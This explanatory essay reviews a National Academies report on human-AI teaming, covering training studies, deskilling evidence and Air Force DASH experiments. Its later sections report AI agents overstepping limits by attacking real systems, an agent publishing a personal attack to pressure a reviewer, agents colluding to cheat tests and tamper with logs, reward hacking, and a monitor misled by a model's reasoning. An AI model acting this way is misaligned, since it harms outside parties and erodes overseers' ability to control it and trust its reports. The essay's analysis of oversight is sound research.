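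Simulation makes this kind of training practical because trainees can experience events that are rare in real operations. The committee suggests adapting existing video games as research platforms.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues similar to the committee's proposal. Crews that included an AI agent flew simulated missions in degraded conditions after one of three kinds of training. One covered only basic skills, another also taught communication and how to respond to automation failures, and the third tried to give people realistic expectations of the AI. The experiment had too little statistical power for firm conclusions.

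Expectations matter because, as Rui Zhang and colleagues found in 2021, people often want AI teammates to be at least as good as human ones. The committee proposed training to teach people what an AI system can and cannot do. It scheduled research on this training for six to ten years after the report, which turned out to be late, since ChatGPT reached the public within a year.

The committee also says that organizations will have to keep reassessing their training as AI systems gain new capabilities. Even an improvement can require retraining. Suppose an update enables the refueling software to handle winter storms but also makes it move tankers more often. An officer who remembers the old weakness will spend her time checking winter forecasts and may be slow to notice that a tanker has moved. A squadron could run the same practice missions after every update and brief its officers on what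 changed.

### Whether an AI system can learn teamwork

The committee wrote that autonomous team members "simply do not understand teamwork-related concepts". It concluded that training would have to concentrate on taskwork until AI advanced. It also expected team training to be difficult with any agent that could not fully understand natural language.

Language models have made the point about language outdated. An instructor can tell a model in ordinary English to warn the officer before it moves a tanker, and the model can answer questions in the discussion after an exercise. A model's ability to describe good teamwork fluently doesn't guarantee that it will work that way.

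*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In each task, a scripted teammate creates a problem, such as by hiding a false result or going quiet when upset. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, so a low score reflects poor teamwork more than a lack of ability. The best score was 82.2 out of 100.

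The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93 percent of the tests of whether they would refuse unsafe shortcuts and report misconduct. They did much worse when a teammate demanded a poor split of resources and threatened to leave. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99 percent of these runs but reached the best deal for the team in only 14 percent.

Across all 18 models, 45 percent of failures came after the model had recognized the problem. That share was much higher in conflicts and lower when the team needed someone to take the initiative. In a closer study of six models, models that noticed an unassigned need acted on it in 73 of 76 runs. They had more trouble noticing the need, especially when they had other work. Three of these models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on quiet days and 72 percent on busy ones.

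These two weaknesses probably need different remedies. An instruction to check colleagues' task lists every ten minutes might help a model that overlooks things, but it would do nothing for one that recognizes a bad deal and accepts it anyway. The benchmark paired the models only with scripts and other language models, so it didn't measure how well they would work with people.

The committee's premise is therefore out of date as a claim about understanding, but it was right that teamwork would be harder to instill than taskwork. The training also has to last. A human crew member remembers last week's exercise, but taking part in an exercise doesn't by itself change a language model's weights, so the lesson is lost unless someone saves it where the model will read it next time or a developer trains the model on it.

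### Attempts to put the training agenda into practice

Sonalysts, a company that works on simulation and training, took up the committee's training objectives. It first looked for a simulated task to use in experiments. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 13 Sonalysts employees with military command experience, 12 of whom completed it. The simulation was meant to resemble the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and forces across all domains, but five of the 12 said they did not know how teams in that plan were structured.

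For a second report with the same title, McCarthy and colleagues asked 19 researchers to take a survey; 11 answered at least part of it and eight finished it. Several replied that suitable open-source simulations already existed. In a third report, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) therefore compared existing options, including the cooking game *Overcooked! 2* and a search-and-rescue task built in *Minecraft*. They reduced a list of 289 features to eight broad criteria and ended up with five candidates.

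This work supports the committee's advice to borrow from video games, but it is about where to run experiments and doesn't test any training method. Two years later, in *Team Training in the Age of AI*, Asiala and McCarthy (2025) still considered it an open question whether an AI partner should be more or less helpful at the start of training.

Other researchers have begun testing how people should practice. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) had eight people play a virtual-reality game about designing train lines with an AI agent that followed spoken requests. Four practiced however they liked, while an experimenter guided the other four, first telling them what to ask the agent to do and later having them use it every 30 seconds.

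In the test sessions, all four guided players used the agent, on average once for every 12 actions of their own. Only one of the other four used it. However, the guided players did not perform better. They had practiced asking the agent for help, so their continued use of it is little evidence of whether the help was useful.

*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study using a logistics game, again found that guided practice made teaming more robust. This time the guided teams also tended to score higher. Working with the agent made the most difference when the stakes were highest. The researchers found this pattern by going back over the data, so it needs confirmation, but it suggests that trainees should learn when to call on an AI system, which a drill every 30 seconds cannot teach.

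Too much structure can make people's work with AI worse. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, who all had the same AI tool. A protocol that required pairs of employees to use the tool together was associated with far fewer documents, and lower-quality ones, than unstructured use. Training that presented AI as a "thought partner" was associated with better individual documents at the top of the quality range.

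Each of these interventions taught people to use a particular tool. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, instead examines whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills needed to work with AI agents. If these skills carry over between systems, an air force would have less to reteach after each update.

### Skills that fade

Practicing with AI leaves people less time to practice without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined which skills suffer from the lack of practice that Bainbridge had warned about. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

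The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

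Pilots who practice hand-flying with the map display on would exercise the skill that had lasted but neglect the one that had weakened. However, the study tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so it shows which skills were weak but not how good the same pilots had been before they relied on automation.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' performance before and after four Polish centers introduced AI to help find polyps. It counts only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

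The drop is worrying because these were experienced doctors and it appeared within only three months. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether doctors had lost the ability to find polyps or had come to expect a prompt and looked less carefully. Practice might restore a lost skill, while doctors who were waiting for a prompt might need only a reminder that the AI was off.

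### Skills that never form

A newcomer who starts out with AI has no earlier skill to lose. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use. ΔK can fall even as the quality of the person's AI-assisted work rises, so records of assisted work cannot show the decline.

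In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI system that writes code.

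The experiment assigned access to AI at random, so it is good evidence that access caused the lower scores. But as InfoQ (2026) points out, the quiz came right after the task, so the result doesn't show how the programmers' skills developed over months. The programmers were also learning something new, so the experiment can't show that AI erodes what experts already know.

Results from other randomized experiments vary widely. The first five rows of the table come from Fan's review, and the last comes from *Coach not crutch* (2025).

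| Participants and type of AI help | Later performance without AI, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 high school mathematics students, GPT-4 tutor | Exam scores 17% lower |
| The same experiment, with a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| 1,222 people in several trials, AI assistance | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| 120 people, unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
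| 211 people, AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| People practicing writing with an AI tool | More improvement after one day |

The two tutors in the mathematics experiment used the same underlying model, so the difference in results probably comes from how they helped. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among participants who asked for solutions. Among the 211, those who asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost theirs once the assistant was gone. Whether people do the thinking themselves seems to matter. But participants in these last two cases chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been stronger learners. *Coach not crutch* is a partial exception, since the writers it studied improved more despite making less effort.

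The same problem affects studies in which people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could request AI help in the middle phase. In the final phase, without AI, those who had requested help averaged 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for the others. Some of those who requested help may have been slower from the start, so the researchers also used a statistical model to separate initial ability from improvement.

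*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern of practice that suggests reliance on AI. Among ordinary users, those who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study's size and length allow it to detect slow changes that a laboratory study would miss. However, it infers AI use from how people practiced, and it cannot rule out that people who were already improving slowly turned to AI for help.

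None of these studies followed a military crew, and Fan argues that the evidence cannot yet support any claim about skills across a whole population. But the mathematics experiment suggests that an air force could configure the same software differently for training and for operations. In training, the refueling software could wait for the officer to choose an area and then point out what she had missed. In operations, it would make the recommendation itself. She would still need some exercises with the operational version to learn how it fails, and regular exercises without software, in which she worked out the fuel and the storm's path herself.

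## What the Air Force and others did with the research agenda

The National Academies report arranges the committee's 57 research objectives by when researchers could expect to meet them. Nine are on transparency and explanation, nine on interaction, nine on human-systems integration, and six on training. The other 24 cover situation awareness, trust, bias, team processes, and models and measures of teams.

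| Horizon | Examples |
|---|---|
| Near (1–5 years) | Measures of a team's effectiveness; what a transparent display should show; methods for designing and testing human-AI teams |
| Middle (6–10 years) | Training that gives people realistic expectations of AI; studies of distrust; extending Playbook control to human-AI teams |
| Far (11–15 years) | AI that learns from people's explanations; trust across networks with several levels of command; preventing shared biases in systems that keep learning |

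Some objectives, such as testing AI systems throughout their working lives, extend over more than one time horizon. The most accessible and foundational work comes first. This includes measures of team performance, because researchers need them to tell whether a new display has improved it.

The committee wrote that, because all the objectives are important, "it is not possible to fully prioritize them". This doesn't follow, since important projects can still differ in cost, chance of success and usefulness to other projects. The 711th Human Performance Wing had asked for promising opportunities. The report's time horizons gave it a rough idea of when each project would be feasible, but if it had money for only ten, it would still have had to choose them itself. However, a ranking would have depended on budgets and missions that the Air Force knew better, and 11 specialists would have had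 to put some of their own fields below others.

### Human-systems integration

The last nine objectives are mostly about how organizations should build and test AI systems. The committee found that AI developers rarely used the methods of human-systems integration, partly because most of them worked outside the military. Its example is a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in clinics in Thailand, and Beede and colleagues learned why only by studying the clinics. The committee therefore wants developers to observe users at work before and during technical testing.

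**Requirements** state what a system must do. Engineers can check a conventional program against them fairly easily because it behaves the same way every time, but a machine learning system can fail on data only slightly different from its training data. The committee wants research on how requirements should express acceptable uncertainty, and on how to map the conditions in which the AI or the person stops being competent. For example, a requirement that the refueling software recommend a safe area would be of little use unless it also specified the kinds of storms the software must handle.

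Fast software cycles let developers release a usable program early and improve it in "sprints" of a few weeks. This helps them respond to users, but the committee cites evidence that teams working this way often misunderstand the requirements and test too little. The committee describes Sebok and colleagues' proposal for a "sprint 0", in which developers study the users' work and plan the whole system before building parts of it. It also wants users to test each update before release, especially if the update changes what they see or how the system behaves.

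Testbeds are simulated or real settings where researchers try out human-AI teams. The committee wants them to be modular, so that a researcher can replace a dataset or an algorithm without rebuilding everything else. It also wants them to contain enough real-world data to expose an AI system's blind spots, and to remain available for retesting after the system enters service.

According to the National Academies, measures of workload and situation awareness are well established. Researchers have too many competing measures of trust, mental models and explanation quality, and need to agree on a common set. They also lack practical ways to measure how much an AI system biases people's decisions and how well a team adapts when conditions go beyond what the AI can handle.

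The committee also recommended that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce, similar to its aircraft mechanics. These workers would check whether a model still suited current conditions, decide when to retrain it and look after its data. Users would log unexpected behavior in a central record.

### The Navy's five priorities

Navy researchers found 57 objectives too many to pursue. They held a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific in San Diego, where 23 experts, mostly in human factors and computer science, shortened the list with advice from active-duty sailors. The organizers wanted work specific enough to fund, sorted by the Navy's needs and by difficulty. The group chose five priorities:

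1. measures of human-AI team effectiveness (near term);
2. testbeds for human-AI teams (near term);
3. task sharing between people and AI (middle term);
4. AI systems' awareness of their human teammates (far term);
5. development teams that combine several disciplines (far term).

None of these priorities comes from the chapters on transparency, trust, bias or training, which contain 26 of the 57 objectives. The choice is still sensible, because good measures and testbeds would help researchers study all four subjects. The workshop left multidisciplinary teams until last because of the technical and organizational difficulties. That decision is odder, because a group of computer scientists with no human-factors specialist would probably struggle with the other four priorities.

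Jason Wong, a researcher at the center, has described a case in which developers gave military users an AI prototype too early, before it was well tested. The users distrusted it immediately and rarely used it. Their opinion did not recover over two weeks, even though the developers repeatedly patched the software. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) lists carrier strike groups, maritime operations centers and uncrewed systems as the settings where the center now studies AI for command and control.

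### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's largest public trials of human-AI teams in command and control are the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software companies and a military coding team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The 711th Human Performance Wing, which sponsored the National Academies report, is a partner in the series.

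The experiments follow the Air Force's Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into more than 50 decisions. Each of the three sprints in 2025 focused on one decision, and in May 2026 an experiment called MASH combined all three.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identified which actions against a target or other object were possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions and about as many errors as people made |
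| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, and accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produced courses of action, which combine weapons, routes, timing and support | Plans in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people; 97% valid for the best tool and 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Performed these three functions in sequence | Faster decisions, according to early analysis |
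| DASH, July 2026 | Helped position and sustain forces | No figures on speed or quality |

In DASH 1, four companies and the military coders worked with US and Canadian battle managers. According to an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Assessors compared their speed and accuracy. Because everyone worked without the AI first, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

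Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. Most of these options are therefore useful only if the software ranks them well, and the commander must then depend on that ranking.

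DASH 3 added British operators. The tasks included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the group that leads the series, said that a bomber might have several ways to reach a target, each with different risks and support. Software can work out many of these plans at once and keep them available as the situation changes.

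For MASH, members of the Space Force joined the Air Force's battle managers as operators. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the operators also served as evaluators, looking for weaknesses in the AI's logic while developers sat behind them and made changes. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied an "orchestrator", software that lets different companies' tools exchange data. One captain said that a week earlier a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

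A Space Force officer led the crew in the July 2026 sprint. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026) offered each company at most $36,000 to take part, enough for a prototype but not for a combat-ready system. During the trials, laboratory software showed operators and developers how each run was going. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the sprint, as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The article gives no numbers for this effect.

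### Plans that would not have worked

The AI's speed is less impressive if some of its plans are unworkable. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran DASH 2, said the AI generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and he expected that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

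In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. The committee had associated this kind of missing requirement with fast software cycles. The error is also hard to catch, because the plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't consider the weather.

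Claude's remarks don't necessarily contradict the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, since people make mistakes too. The Department of War also reports that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 1,800 of every 6,000 recommendations would be invalid.

The 97 percent result from DASH 3 appears to answer this concern, but Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

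- The organizers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare.
- People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The people forgot parts of it under pressure, which the software did not.
- The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.
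- Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the operators' overall result. It provides little evidence about the weakness Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

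Only 48 percent of the operators' own plans were valid in this scenario, so the operators may not have been good judges of the AI's plans either. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, but an airman who doesn't know how a jammer works could miss the same problem in the AI's plan as in their own. The unfamiliar scenario therefore made the AI look more useful, but it probably also made the operators worse at checking its plans.

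### What the experiments measured

The committee wanted to know how the whole human-AI team performs, including when the AI is wrong, but the public results of DASH mostly describe the software's speed and the quality of its output.

| What the committee wanted to measure | What the Air Force has published |
|---|---|
| Speed and quality of the team's work | Speed, number of options and validity, often for the software alone |
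| Workload and situation awareness | The wing collected workload data in DASH 2, but no figures are public |
| Trust, with reliable measures | Operators' comments |
| Errors that people make because of the AI | Nothing |
| Adaptation when the AI fails | Nothing |

DASH 1 came closest to measuring a team, because it compared battle managers' decision times with and without the software. DASH 3's headline figures compare the best tool's plans with people's plans. They don't show how often operators accepted the AI's bad plans or rejected its good ones. The public accounts also don't describe how assessors decided whether a plan was valid.

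The evidence on trust is similarly thin. A lieutenant in DASH 3 called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust in the AI. Her trust may have been well calibrated, since she saw the plans as a starting point that needed work, or it may have been the beginning of overtrust. To tell which, researchers would have to compare her trust with the validity of the particular plans she used.

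The Air Force may have recorded more than it has released. If its software logged each recommendation and the operator's response, the wing could count both kinds of mistake without another experiment.

The Air Force and the committee also use "on the loop" differently. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses it to mean that the computer prepares and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. Because nothing happens until the person decides, this requires much less trust in the software than the committee's version, in which the system acts without waiting for approval. The DASH results are therefore not evidence for the committee's kind of on-the-loop control.

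### Influence and resemblance

The Navy workshop shows the report's influence most clearly, because it was held to shorten the committee's list. Sonalysts also started from the report, using its training objectives. Both efforts produced more plans or preparations for research than new findings about human-AI teams.

There seems to be no public record of an Air Force Research Laboratory program that credits the report as its source, although several have objectives similar to the report's. Charles River Analytics' *Developing a testbed for evaluating human-AI collaboration to enable safer, smarter interactions* describes a platform for testing user interface designs. The laboratory awarded the company a further $1.7 million for the platform. DAGSI's *Making Do with More* (2025), a research topic for graduate students that the wing sponsors, concerns the training needs of people likely to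 work with AI. The laboratory's *Human AI Co-Learning for Adaptive Teaming in Space Operations* is about AI agents that learn from their human teammates.

The report may have influenced these projects, but they could also have come from the laboratory's earlier research. The laboratory was studying how people work with autonomous systems before it commissioned the committee, as Draper's work on play-based control shows.

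The case for influence on DASH is also circumstantial. The wing that paid for the report helped to run the experiments, which bring software developers and human-factors researchers together. The orchestrator also provides much of the modular testbed the committee wanted. But in its solicitation, the Air Force Research Laboratory justifies the July 2026 sprint by citing the Pentagon's plan for joint command and control and the Transformational Model. An organization that wanted to compare several companies' software quickly would have had good reason to build a modular system anyway. Published figures on how operators respond to the AI's mistakes would be better evidence of influence, because the committee stressed this problem and the organizers of a contest over speed could easily ignore it.

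## Language-model agents and the report's assumptions about AI

Language-model agents now test the committee's forecast that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future". They also test the assumption, common in team research, that teammates share a goal. The committee questioned this assumption but did not foresee all the ways it could fail.

### The four limits

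The forecast is based on four limits of AI that the National Academies committee listed in the report's first chapter: brittleness, weak perception, hidden biases and the lack of a causal model. The committee expected the list to change.

A brittle system performs well only in situations that its programming or training data cover. In a new kind of situation, it over-generalizes from what it has learned. The committee added that even a system that can learn on the job would need time, repeated experience and useful feedback.

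ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player in small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the test came out in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 percent.

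Models can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, which readers would not have expected from the committee's account of brittleness. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it, so an air force that tests a model in one setup doesn't know how well it will perform in another.

The committee's claim about causation is its most outdated claim about AI. It wrote that machine learning is simple pattern recognition, so AI cannot predict events, simulate the effects of its actions or reflect on past ones. But a player has to anticipate the effects of its moves to get far in ARC-AGI-3. Agents also plan ahead in real computer systems, where later steps depend on how other people's software responds to earlier ones. Researchers can still argue about whether a neural network that does this has a causal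 model or only very good patterns, but the practical conclusion that AI cannot foresee the results of its actions is out of date.

The claim about perception covers language and images. Language is no longer a serious obstacle. For images, the claim is about recognizing objects in "noisy" conditions, such as a truck seen through smoke. ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence on this because its games have clean, simple graphics. The DASH experiments don't resolve the question either, because staff introduced the weather by hand.

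Of the AI limitations the report describes, hidden bias still applies best to language-model agents. The committee worried that people would fail to notice a system's biases because they cannot easily inspect its logic. Several security incidents in 2026 show how serious such a bias can be in a capable agent.

### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to a public software repository and got into a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

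To test whether the model could recognize evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 percent of these items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognize the signs of a real system, but it explained them away during the task. On Endsley's three levels, this was mostly a failure of comprehension rather than perception.

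Anthropic's explanation is partly what the committee would have expected. Many of the company's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and a later search of the training data found no single cause.

However, engineers can now measure and reduce such a bias, at least in part. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more training in accepting limits averaged about 2.8. Anthropic left some early training of this kind out of the released model, which employees found more usable, but now considers the omission a mistake.

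The committee expected AI to be inadequate at both "recognizing and operating in" novel situations. In this incident, Mythos 5 operated effectively in a situation that nobody had planned, but it failed to recognize what the situation was. This is more dangerous than the incompetence the committee expected, because a less capable model would probably have got stuck before it did any harm.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more of the blame on the tests, because one outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic had similarly called the first three incidents closer to operational failures in July. Proper isolation would have prevented all of them. But the configuration error explains only how the models reached real systems, not why Mythos 5 continued despite good evidence that it should stop. In another incident, an internal research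 model stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### What the results mean for military operations

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a good reason not to rule out AI for a planning problem just because the problem is unfamiliar. They are much weaker evidence that AI could handle surprises in war, for several reasons:

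- The games respond consistently, whereas an enemy hides information and plants false reports.
- A player can learn from a bad move, but a commander can't fire a missile to see what happens.
- Each game has a definite goal. A military order may leave open how much risk or civilian harm is acceptable.
- Developers had eight months to prepare for this kind of test, and an air force may get no warning of a new enemy tactic.

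The committee was especially concerned that adversaries would exploit AI's weaknesses, and the Mythos 5 case suggests one way they might do so. The model's instructions contained one false statement, that it had no internet access, and the resulting belief lasted through most of a run of almost 1,900 actions. If an enemy gave an agent a false belief early in a mission, that belief might be equally persistent. This is an inference from an accident, though, because nobody deliberately planted the belief in the Mythos 5 case.

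The committee's forecast is too pessimistic about novel problems in software and games. There is too little evidence to say whether it still holds for novel situations in combat. The DASH experiments add little to that evidence, because the Air Force has published nothing on how its teams adapt when the AI fails.

### Whether the case for oversight survives

The committee argues that people must do some of the work because AI handles novel situations badly. That argument fails wherever the forecast is wrong. If tests showed that software usually handles unexpected events well, an air force could not justify keeping a planner in a job on the grounds that software handles them badly.

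The case for human oversight is stronger because it doesn't require the person to be better at the work. People remain legally and morally accountable for the use of force. Someone also has to decide what a system may not do while pursuing its goal. In the four Claude incidents, none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. A human security tester would probably have asked before attacking a real company, but an agent may need an explicit limit.

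Stating the limit once may not be enough. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave all systems outside the task alone. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This is a problem for directability, since an agent could become less likely to follow an officer's initial order as the mission goes on.

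A person could not easily have supervised these runs by watching them, since each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found the incidents only later, by searching its records. One happened in January and was not found until August.

Automatic checks are faster, but they can be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. The model's claim that everything was simulated apparently persuaded the monitor. This closely resembles human-AI team bias, except that the influenced checker is also an AI system.

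It therefore makes most sense for people to oversee such agents by setting limits in advance and deciding the cases that automatic checks flag, rather than by reviewing each recommendation, as people did in many of the committee's experiments. The checks would not depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing. This is close to the 1951 advice that machines should do the monitoring, but people would still have the hard job of noticing when the checks are wrong.

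### Teammates that do not share a goal

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that all team-based interaction implicitly assumes shared values and goals. They consider aligning AI agents with human objectives one of the two main gaps in research on human-AI teams, partly because people often struggle to say what their objectives are. Yet in their definition of human-AI teaming, people and agents work toward shared goals, which presupposes this alignment.

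In its chapter on trust, the National Academies committee questioned the assumption, citing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, and Murderbot, a fictional security robot. Its main concern was conflict between local and broader goals, as when a squadron leader wants to protect a unit that an AI system is prepared to sacrifice. The committee noted that a truly autonomous agent could presumably disobey its orders.

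The report's chapter on team processes lists goal alignment as a research gap. According to the National Academies, teammates may have different goals as long as these don't conflict. That rule is hard to apply when the agent's goal is to finish its assigned task. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Contributing code and reviewing it are normally compatible goals, and here they conflicted only when the volunteer rejected the code.

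The committee's examples all involve a system that has a different goal from its teammates or information they lack. The report's chapters on AI's limits, team processes and trust do not consider an agent that accepts the assigned goal and then finds a way to appear to meet it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Suppose the Air Force judges the refueling software by how many fighters fall below their fuel reserves. The software could improve its score by lowering the reserve figure in the database or by canceling missions, neither of which would leave the fighters better off. It could do either without a rival goal or secret information.

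Reward hacking can begin in training, where developers reward a model for work that passes an automatic check. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that considers what its grader will reward and acts on that, even when the designers intended something else. Situation structures, the committee's tool for studying trust, would not reveal this problem, because a planner filling in the table would record the agent's official goal.

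### Cheating that spreads

The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents worked alone, and the company found no attempt to hide their actions. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skill. They spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their results, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that grew out of this effort.

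Greenblatt was one of three investigators who conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, which is a short time to investigate an incident involving so many agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) helps explain how such behavior might spread. It reports 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. Agents were forbidden to write code just to satisfy a test and told to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' work. The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

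| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. When the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, which is an ordinary description of automatic grading, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

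Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spread less when the record marked it as rejected. Agents can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Correct labels would remove the permission, but agents could still learn the method unless the cheat were deleted from the record, and Vaid did not test deletion.

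Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record had marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept only work that has passed hidden tests.

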